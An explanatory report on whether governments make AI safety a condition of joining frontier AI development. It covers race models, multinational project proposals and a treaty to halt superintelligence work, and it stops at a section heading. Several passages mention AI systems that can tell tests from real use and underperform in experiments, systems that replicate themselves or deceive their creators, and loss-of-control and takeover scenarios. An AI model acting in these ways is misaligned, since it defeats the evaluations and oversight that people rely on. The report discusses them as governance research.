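# Is Safety a Condition for Countries to Join Frontier AI Development? Safety Commitments under Competitive Pressure

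## What it means for a country to take part in frontier AI, and what counts as a safety commitment

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and also the work of building them. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, analysing documents or operating a computer. Developers train one on thousands of specialised chips by feeding enormous amounts of text, images and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changing the weights until the output is useful.

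Nobody has fixed an exact boundary for frontier AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term loosely for particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026), a study with co-leads in China and Britain, also defines it by capability. The study sets no threshold for computing power because the frontier moves as the technology improves. A country that keeps developing the same kind of AI can therefore fall behind the frontier.

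### Who builds it, and why governments matter

Private companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 "notable" models from 2025, 87 of them produced by companies working alone. The United States had 50, China 30, South Korea five, and Britain, France and Canada one each. The count uses a list that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by hand and keeps adding to, and many of the models on it fall short of the frontier. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, cites figures from South Korea's science ministry for the same year that are higher but give the same ranking, with 59 models for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea.

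The gaps between the top models are small. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index on 3 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that an earlier Anthropic model had reached 93 days before. Companies may have had better models in private for longer, so the real gap could be greater. Still, a developer that delayed a release by three months for extra testing would give up a lead of about that length over a model its customers can download.

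Most of the money is also private. Stanford HAI puts the US government's AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024 at about $20.4 billion, against $285.9 billion of private investment in the country in 2025. Governments matter mainly because they control things that the companies need. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and US export rules limit where advanced chips may go. Those rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that other countries produce with American technology. AI data centres need permits and grid connections for their electricity. Stanford HAI's latest figures put their power capacity at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York State uses at peak demand. Governments are also large customers, and Brookings argues that public purchasing could give suppliers outside the two leading countries the steady revenue they lack.

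### Building, joining, hosting and buying

A country takes part in frontier AI when its government builds, funds, hosts or jointly owns it. The control governments get in return varies widely.

Some governments back a national AI system. South Korea supports rival domestic consortia that develop Korean models. Japan's industrial technology agency has selected Noetra, a venture with 44 investors, to develop models for robots and industry. In the United States, a presidential order of November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. The Korean and Japanese projects may not count as frontier AI, since Brookings judges that Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. A national system also does not make a country independent. Noetra plans to run on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, which gives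 Washington leverage over it.

Governments can also pool their money, computers or ownership in a multinational project. Europe has gone furthest in sharing computers. Its joint supercomputing programme drove much of the growth in state-backed AI computing clusters across Europe and Central Asia, from three in 2018 to 44 in 2025. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, backed by up to €10 billion of public money. But sharing computers falls far short of sharing a frontier model. The 20 organisations in Stanford HAI's ranking for 2025 are companies, universities and research institutes, and none is an intergovernmental body. Much of the debate about the terms on which countries would join a common frontier project is therefore about a hypothetical project.

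Hosting requires less of a government. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, has extended its Stargate data-centre programme through partnerships in the United Arab Emirates, Britain, Argentina, South Korea, India and Norway. The host provides a site and electricity but does not automatically get a say in which models run there or how their developer tests them.

Buying access does not count as taking part. A buyer pays to use a finished system over the internet, can stop paying at any time, and has little influence over how the developer makes the next one. Buyers can also lose access without warning, as they did in June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users. This dependence affects middle powers most. These are countries such as Canada, Germany or Japan that have substantial wealth, talent or supply-chain positions but no leading frontier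 developer.

Near-frontier Chinese models cost very little to obtain, so the commercial case for a middle power to build its own is weak, as Brookings concedes. The usual argument for doing it anyway is "AI sovereignty", which Stanford HAI defines as a state's capacity to make its own decisions about developing, using and governing AI. For computing capacity in particular, Stanford HAI lists the motives as less reliance on foreign providers, less exposure to foreign law and continuity of access in a crisis. Safety is not on the list, but that is at most weak evidence that it isn't a motive, because a government can want both control and safety.

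### What "safe" covers

Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious use or through malfunction. For the question of who joins and why, it helps to divide the harms a little further:

- **Accidents** are failures that nobody intended, such as a system that gives dangerous medical advice or an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) that deletes the wrong records.
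- **Misuse** is deliberate: someone employs the system for a cyberattack, say, or for help with a biological weapon.
- **Loss of control** means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to get it back.

Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a kind of malfunction. This report lists it separately because it would harm different people. Accidents mostly hurt the places that use the system, so a government can protect its citizens by waiting. Misuse crosses borders more easily. Loss of control could harm every country, including those that had refused any involvement with the technology. A government worried about accidents therefore has a clear reason to demand safety before it joins, while one worried about loss of control gains much less by staying away and might even join to influence how others build.

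Safety assurance is evidence that a system will not cause serious harm. It can come from tests, outside audits, or a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. All of this evidence is currently weaker than a cautious government would like. Developers in older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets, but according to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet offer comparable guarantees for AI. Some models can distinguish tests from real use, and some have performed below their true ability in experiments. A government that required the standard of proof it expects of an airliner could not yet join any frontier AI effort, so a government that wants to join must decide how much less proof it will accept.

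Many governments would also struggle to judge the evidence. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

A safety commitment is a public promise, by a company or a state, to test, limit, delay or stop AI development under stated conditions. Many have an if-then form, in which the developer adds protections or halts if a model reaches some dangerous level of ability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. If its promises are modest, a developer could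 keep them all and still release a system that nobody knows to be safe. Promises are also hard to rely on without verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement.

### How a race wears safety down

Race dynamics are the way each competitor's fear of falling behind changes what all of them do. A small example with invented numbers shows how this works.

Two countries, A and B, are each building a frontier system. The first to finish gains benefits worth 100. If they work at the same speed, each has an even chance of finishing first, worth 50 on average. Each can either test thoroughly or rush, and a country that tests always finishes after one that rushes. But each country that rushes adds a 20% chance of a disaster in which *both* countries lose 100, which lowers the average result for each by 20. The cells give the average result for A, then for B.

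| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 50, 50 | −20, 80 |
| **A rushes** | 80, −20 | 10, 10 |

If B tests, A does better by rushing (80 against 50). If B rushes, A still does better by rushing (10 against −20). B faces the same choice, so both rush and end up with 10, although both would have had 50 if they had tested. They rush without being reckless or misinformed, because each government leaves out of its calculation the 20 that the other loses from its haste. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe the general problem in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*: whoever pays for safety bears the whole cost while everyone benefits, so each party is tempted to let others pay.

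The result depends heavily on the safety-performance trade-off, which is how much a competitor's own safety work slows or weakens it. Suppose testing takes only a little time, so that a country that tests still wins 40% of the time against one that rushes. Testing now brings a higher payoff than rushing whatever the rival does, 50 rather than 40 if the rival tests and 20 rather than 10 if it rushes. Both countries therefore test, without a treaty or any change in what they want.

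Fear of a disaster can have the same effect, but it has to be considerable. With the original numbers, rushing remains the better choice until a disaster would cost each country more than 250, two and a half times the prize. Staying out of the race does not help below that point either. A country that stays out while its rival rushes wins nothing and still bears an average loss of 20, which is worse than the 10 it would get by rushing too. Much of the disagreement about what governments will do is about whether they see the danger as above or below a threshold like this one.

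The countries could also both agree to test under a common rule, which is a limit that binds all competitors. This would be a form of pacing, which means deliberately advancing AI more slowly than is possible so that safety work can keep up. Each country would then have 50 but could still get 80 by cheating, which is why verification is such a large part of proposals for common rules.

### Joining conditions and entry rules

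"Safety is a condition for joining" can mean two things, and people who use the phrase do not always notice which one they mean.

A joining condition is something a government itself demands before it takes part. For example, if several countries planned a joint frontier AI project and asked Canada for money and hydroelectric power, the Canadian government might reply that it would contribute only after independent auditors had examined the safety case.

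An entry rule is something others demand of a government or company before they let it take part. Suppose the countries that control the supply of advanced chips agree to sell them only to states that admit inspectors to their data centres and accept a cap on the size of training runs. Brazil's government might sign because it wants the chips, even if it has no particular worry about AI safety.

Both stories end with a government signing a safety document, so they may look alike from the outside, but they fail in different ways. Canada's condition fails if its government comes to fear being left out more than it fears the system, and it achieves little if the project can find money and power elsewhere. The chip suppliers' rule can work even if Brazil's government doesn't care about safety at all, but it fails if a second supplier sells chips without inspections. A downloadable model three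 months behind the frontier would also weaken it. A long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that governments want safety, since all of them may have signed to get the chips. And even if no government ever insists on safety of its own accord, entry rules might still work.

An entry rule need not concern safety. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would bar signatories from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The letter would make loyalty to Washington a condition of membership, but Brookings notes that outsiders could not establish whether the department would ever send it.

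### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical models, such as the very simple table above, show what follows from stated assumptions. They are useful for identifying what the outcome depends on, such as the size of the trade-off or of the feared disaster, but not for measuring those sizes. In experiments and simulation games, researchers observe how real people act in a version of the race, which helps test the assumption that everyone decides by calm calculation. But the stakes are small, and students or officials who play ministers for an afternoon don't face the pressures that real ministers do.

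In the history of other technologies, governments faced real stakes when they had to choose between speed and caution over weapons, reactors or aircraft. The cases are few, and each differs from AI in some way that a sceptic could object to. This history is most useful where records show who asked for a safety rule and what they would have done without it, because that distinguishes a joining condition from an entry rule.

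The recent conduct of companies, governments and armed forces is the most direct evidence and in some ways the hardest to interpret. Public statements in favour of safety require almost no sacrifice. A government that declines to join a project may leave no record of doing so, and one that joins and then publishes safety principles may or may not have cared about them beforehand. Cases in which a company or government gave something up for safety are more informative, such as when a company delayed a release while a rival went ahead, or a government turned down an offer of money or chips.

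## The argument that governments will join only if safety is assured

Governments routinely refuse technologies that nobody has shown to be safe. They keep untested medicines out of pharmacies and unlicensed reactors off the grid. If they treat frontier AI in the same way, they will stay out of any project until its builders can show that it won't cause a disaster. The argument for expecting this has four steps:

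1. National leaders answer for disasters, so they avoid projects that could cause one.
2. A state gains nothing from a system it cannot control.
3. Allies and voters will not back a project they believe to be unsafe, and a government cannot keep a project of this size going without them.
4. Governments will therefore demand safety assurance before they take part.

### Who defends it

Nobody appears to have defended all four steps together in print. Writers have defended parts of the argument, some much more fully than others.

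The claim about control has the most committed supporter, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental tasks at least as well as people. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) called the race to AGI a "suicide race", arguing that engineers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it and that both sides would lose massively if either one finished. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group he leads, Tegmark also rejected the idea that a national AGI project would serve national security.

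Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and that help with specific goals. Governments would let companies sell any tool that met national safety standards. They would hold back AGI until its developers could give numerical guarantees like those for nuclear reactors, where Tegmark puts the accepted risk of a meltdown below 0.0001% a year. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and then to strong-arm other countries into following. In the terms used earlier, safety would be a joining condition for the United States and China and an entry rule for other countries.

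The weak point of the argument is the word "cannot". A state gains nothing from a system that has escaped its control, but a government deciding whether to build one faces only a risk of losing control, and governments do take risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

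Some writers also argue that assurance should come first, but they mostly say what governments ought to do. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, proposes requiring frontier developers to show the authorities in their own country that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, such as replicating themselves autonomously or deceiving their creators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, goes further with a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until developers can build it safely. Neither text predicts that governments will refuse to take part until safety is assured. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

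The remaining claims, about leaders and voters, have the thinnest support. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy and doubts that middle powers will ever build a frontier system, comes closest to defending them. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) observes that cautious governments would have to stake their "fiscal credibility and political fate" on a speculative technical bet. The failure that would end careers here is spending half a trillion dollars on a model that nobody wants. Leicht does expect safety fears to matter later, since some members will dislike paying to reach the frontier if it frightens their voters. But he treats this as a cost to manage, and sets aside about $80 billion for electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and compensation for people the project harms. If he is right, governments can buy off much of the public's fear without showing that the system is safe.

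### A simple decision rule

The arithmetic below uses invented numbers to help show where the argument holds, though no cabinet decides in quite this way.

Let V be what a state gains by joining a frontier project and X what it loses by being left behind. L is the loss from a disaster. The chance of that disaster is q if the state joins and q₀ if it stays out. On average, joining is worth V − qL and staying out is worth −X − q₀L. The state does better by joining when

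V + X > (q − q₀)L

The left side is the state's whole benefit from joining rather than staying out. The right side is only the risk that the state adds by joining, so it excludes any risk the state would face anyway, however large.

Suppose V = 10, X = 20, L = 1,000 and q = 5%, so the benefit of joining is 30. If the state would still face a 4% risk by staying out, joining adds one percentage point of risk, for an expected loss of 10, and the state joins. If the risk of staying out is only 1%, joining adds four points, for an expected loss of 40, and the state refuses, even though the project is equally dangerous in both cases.

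| Situation | Risk if it joins | Risk if it stays out | Result of joining | Result of staying out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project goes ahead almost unchanged without the state | 5% | 4% | −40 | −60 | Joins |
| The project largely depends on the state | 5% | 1% | −40 | −30 | Refuses |
| The project depends on the state, and safety work cuts the risk of joining | 2% | 1% | −10 | −30 | Joins |
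| The project goes ahead anyway, and the state can make it safer from inside | 3% | 4% | −20 | −60 | Joins |

In the top row, the state expects joining to leave it 40 worse off than if AI had never been developed, but it joins because it expects staying out to leave it 60 worse off. Signing on to a joint project therefore doesn't show that a government thinks the project is safe.

The risk a state faces by staying out depends on whether the disaster would cross borders and whether the project needs that state. The argument works well for a government that fears accidents, since most accidents affect only the places where people use the system. It works badly for a government that fears loss of control, because refusing to join protects it from that disaster only if the refusal stops the project or makes it safer. James Cleverly, then British foreign secretary, made a similar point about including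 China in the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The AI-safety centre CeSIA quotes him as saying Britain could not keep its public safe from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations.

For most countries, the risk is nearly the same whether they join or stay out, so under the rule they should join even a very dangerous project. The exceptions are countries that a project would struggle to replace. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and if the Dutch held back, a project might slow down enough to matter. The few governments that could enforce a joining condition therefore also have the strongest reason to set one. Blomquist and colleagues have a related worry, that talk of shared responsibility might let the leading developers and their home states escape accountability for a danger they have the most power to reduce.

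Leaders' interests can also differ from their countries', and this is the best argument for the claim about disasters and political careers. Suppose a leader would suffer a further loss of 500 in blame if disaster followed a decision to join, and none if it came from a project abroad. At a 5% chance of disaster, that adds 25 to the expected loss from joining. In the top row, the total rises from 10 to 35, more than the benefit of 30, so the leader now refuses. Blame might therefore deter a leader when the national interest would not. But voters can also punish a leader for letting the country fall behind, which raises X, and after the worst disasters there would be no election. Blame is probably the strongest deterrent when the possible accident is large enough to cause a scandal but small enough for the political system to survive.

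All these figures also represent leaders' beliefs, which may be far from those of researchers. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI advances at around 10%, and argue that even this should be enough to make governments act. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers without concrete experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A leader who puts the danger close to zero has no reason to ask for assurance. A leader who accepts the 10% but thinks the country's choices won't change it has no reason to ask either. That leader has a reason to want a common rule, but that isn't a reason to stay out.

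### What designers of joint projects offer governments

People who design international AI projects have to guess what would persuade governments to join, and their guesses are weak evidence of what governments want. Still, anyone promoting a project has a reason to choose the argument most likely to work, and several of these designers worry a great deal about safety themselves.

The most prominent proposal for middle powers is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), written by 29 academics and policy specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*. (The first-named author, Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, is not the David Abecassis who helped draft the treaty.) The paper argues that countries outside the United States and China have two bad options. They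 can depend on American or Chinese AI and risk the supplier copying their data, cutting off their service or withholding the best capabilities, or they can limit their use of foreign AI and fall behind economically and militarily. It concludes that only a joint project would give them frontier AI and sovereignty at a bearable price. It projects that a single leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster for it will cost about $20.6 billion.

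The memo presents a commitment to responsible development as "a strategic goal and talent attractor", not as something governments would require before they sign. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and the memo argues that many of them would like to work somewhere more careful and open than a private company. It also argues that reliable systems would appeal to industries that need to trust AI before they use it widely. But it advises members to move fast because costs are rising and latecomers risk lasting weakness, and that advice would be hard to combine with waiting for a safety case.

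The versions for wider audiences have the same emphasis. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI blog that gives its writers' views and not the OECD's, argues that holding back is riskier than dependence. In DPIR's *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project* (2025), an interview with Oxford's politics department, Harack, a co-author of the memo, listed three benefits for members: reliable access, a say in governing AI, and stronger AI industries at home. The Paris Peace Forum's press release, *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), gives sovereignty as the motive in its title.

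Bengio signed the memo, and in 2023 he put the chance that AI turns out catastrophically at 20%, according to Scher and colleagues. If people with such fears thought finance ministers would insist on safety, the memo would probably open with it. But the group may have judged sovereignty to be the better argument, and some of the 29 signatories probably care more about sovereignty than safety.

Leicht's motive is the fear of being excluded, which he states more bluntly. He wrote after an American order in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models, which he describes as collateral damage from a domestic dispute. He argues that if frontier AI is decisive and Washington is unreliable, a country must own a frontier system or be at the mercy of those who do. He puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years. About $275–300 billion would pay for some three million advanced chips and the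 data centres to hold them. Staff would cost about another $65 billion, partly because researchers would have to give up valuable shares in American companies to join. Renting computers for the early work and buying existing AI firms in the member countries would cost around $25 billion each. The itemised budget has no separate line for safety testing.

The likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. To keep members from leaving for a better offer from Washington, he would have them commit most of their money at the start and lose it if they leave. This may be necessary to hold the coalition together, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if governments joined only when safety was assured, because a member that became alarmed halfway through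 would have to give up its stake to leave. Leicht thinks none of this will happen, and says readers may take the plan as proof of how unrealistic AI sovereignty is.

The philosopher William MacAskill describes a project centred on the United States in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he calls work in progress. He models the project on Intelsat, the international consortium set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, for their role in making chips. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

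Ownership determines votes. The United States would hold 52%, and the other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", half of it split equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, though companies would have no vote. The United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to build into the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

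A country outside the project is in good standing if it agrees not to train frontier models. In return it gets cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that the members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty, and its share of the equity. A country that refuses loses all AI-related trade. MacAskill intends this entry rule to make outsiders keep at least minimal safety standards even if they don't want to join.

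MacAskill wants the project to have a temporary monopoly so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, and his draft treaty requires extensive testing to minimise the risk of losing control. But the reason he gives for countries other than the United States to join is that they would otherwise have little control over AGI or share in its benefits, and at worst would risk "total disempowerment". He does expect members to make checks and balances a condition, because each will fear domination by the others. Under his plan, every founding government could switch off the project's data centres, and nobody could decrypt the finished model without two-thirds of the founders. These measures are meant to prevent an American takeover, but they would also let a frightened member halt a dangerous system. That moves the project closer to the bottom row of the table, where fear of disaster is a reason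 to join.

Observers of AI diplomacy describe much the same priorities. *Global Governance of AI*, the Future of Life Institute's overview of governance proposals, says that countries away from the frontier are likely to demand a share of the benefits as a condition of joining a common regime. Analysts at Chatham House, the London think tank, write that middle powers' anxiety about access to frontier technology has made them less willing to accept strict governance. In terms of the decision rule, X has grown. None of these writers expects governments to begin by demanding a safety case.

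### A treaty to wait until it is safe

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the only proposal motivated mainly by safety. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit several 2025 models had already exceeded. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 top-end 2022-generation chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, which would let developers get the same results with fewer chips.

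The conditions for lifting the halt come closer than anything else in these plans to a full definition of safety assurance. They might include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that the methods will work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues think meeting these conditions could take decades.

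Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to act out of their own fear once their leaders understand the danger. Other countries might come to share that fear, and Scher and colleagues expect most to sign because of it. For reluctant states, they propose offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, then imposing economic sanctions if that fails. So even the people most convinced of the danger think some governments would need incentives or pressure to accept a safety rule.

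They also give a reason not to expect any government to wait alone. They estimate that a pause by the United States would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. This fits the decision rule, because the outside risk stays high when others carry on.

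### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

All of this assumes that a state gains something by building superintelligence first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) disputes this by accepting the usual case for racing and following it through. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival, and that states understand this, act rationally and care above all about survival.

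If so, they argue, a racing state would have to avoid three dangers in turn. Its rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack the data centres before it was finished. If nobody attacked, the state might lose control of the system. A decisive advantage is only likely if AI improves extremely fast, which leaves little time to develop methods of control, and losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be exceptionally dangerous. Finally, even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their own country, so an American project meant to defend democracy could end democracy in the United States.

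Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will too. They deny that a country does better by rushing while its rival tests, as it did in the previous section's invented race. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their printed table swaps the two sides' numbers, which doesn't match their text.) Holding back is then the better choice whenever a state thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same, so verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

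That result depends on the numbers, and a different set gives a more worrying one. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. Under the decision rule, a government that cares only about its own survival will build, because the outside risk is higher than the inside one. To change that decision, someone would have to bring the 20% below 10% by verifying that China isn't building. The assurance that matters most to this government is therefore about its rival, and better evidence that its own system is safe would only make it more willing to build.

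The government's decision depends heavily on that second figure. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they suspect that American technology companies have exaggerated the threat. If the correct figure were 5%, the same hard-headed government would hold back.

The best counterargument is that a race is safer with a careful country well in front. Rendall and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The leader could use part of its lead for extra safety work at the critical moment, and could oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. A country level with its rivals would fall behind if it stopped to test. MacAskill accepts a version of this argument. His joint project would pay for training runs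 perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone else would attempt, so that it was far enough ahead to slow down when necessary.

Katzke and Futerman answer that a rival that can see it is losing has a reason to attack, and one that thinks it can still win will leave the leader no time to spare. I put less weight on the risk of attack than they do, because Rendall and colleagues point out that neither nuclear power is likely to start a war over what looks like harmless research.

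The danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving very fast, which is also when Aschenbrenner wants to use up the lead.

The second half of their answer is harder to rebut. The American lead over China is only about three to six months, according to the estimates already given. MacAskill thinks that even a few months could be hugely valuable. But the government holding that lead would have to want to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global AI dominance while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

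## Models of how competition lowers safety

Before the current race began, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a mathematical model of the idea that a country with a comfortable lead can be careful. *Racing to the Precipice*, their report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, calculates how much safety a leading team would choose if everyone knew how far ahead it was. Several later models start from theirs and change an assumption, sometimes with the opposite result.

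### How much safety a lead buys

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and computers, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

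Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s to it on average. Or it can overtake. To make up the gap it has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, and since it would then be the winner, about s − Δ is also what it can expect to get. Overtaking is better when

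s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it sets its safety at Δ/e. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the formula Armstrong and colleagues give is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recovers the same formula as a special case of a broader model and also works out what the second team does. When the lead is smaller than e, that team keeps its safety Δ below the leader's, so that it would win if the leader took any further precaution.

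With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Second team's result if it lets the leader win | Second team's result if it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The same lead can mean an 80% chance of disaster or none, depending only on how much the teams mind losing to each other. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control of AI, as in the previous section's example, has an enmity of 1. It would be completely safe only with a lead of 1, all of which would be used up by taking full precautions. Nobody knows how to convert an American lead of three to six months into a value of Δ, so the formula can't show whether that lead is close to enough.

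Enmity may be easier to change than the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives half the prize to causes that all the teams value as highly as their own success, losing is half as bad for each team. In the middle row of the table, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the leader's safety doubles to 0.8. Shares in a joint AI project, like the ones MacAskill would give to countries in good standing, might work the same way for governments. But the losers have to believe the winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such an advantage might be able to escape its promise.

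The same mathematics applies to companies and states, though e is presumably higher between hostile governments than between companies whose staff move back and forth. The results depend most on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Under that assumption, a rival that cuts just enough corners is certain to overtake the leader, so the leader has to respond to every threat.

### More teams, and more knowledge of them

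Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk before anyone knows who will lead. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability matters a lot compared with the time that precautions take. With μ = 2 and enmity at its highest, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
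| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add danger, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. But if teams know only their own capability and μ is high enough, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

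The multinational projects in the previous section could raise this risk. A frontier developer owned by Canada, Australia and the European Union would be one more competitor, and in the bottom row a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, so in their model a project that absorbed an existing competitor would be safer than one that started from nothing.

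In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or anyone else's position, because none of them can tell whether cutting corners would change who wins. If this holds more generally, verification could make teams less safe, since inspectors who check an agreement may also reveal how close the rivals are.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this is true only in a certain kind of race. They model two states competing for a military technology, such as a powerful AI system or a biological weapon. The state with the better performance (capability minus safety) is more likely to win but isn't certain to, and a number they call decisiveness sets how much a given lead raises its chance of winning. A state ahead by 0.2 in performance has a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. When decisiveness is low, skipping safety tests adds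 danger but improves a state's chance of winning very little, so states mostly don't skip them.

When states already know their own capabilities, learning about a rival's has two effects. States that find they are far apart compete less hard, while states that find they are level cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger unless the race is very decisive. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge of one's own until decisiveness reaches about 6. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge, but governments are unlikely to know so little about their own programmes.

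It's hard to say which kind of race frontier AI is, because nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when builders know how to turn resources into progress. AI developers know this fairly well, because their models' performance tends to rise predictably with computing power. This is a rough indication that frontier AI is towards the dangerous end of the range.

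They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This suits AI better, because a losing developer still trains and tests dangerous systems. Each state's own precautions then protect it less, so it takes fewer of them. The level of safety that both states choose can fall by half if the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, enmity is at its highest and neither state knows its capability.

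### Laggards that gamble

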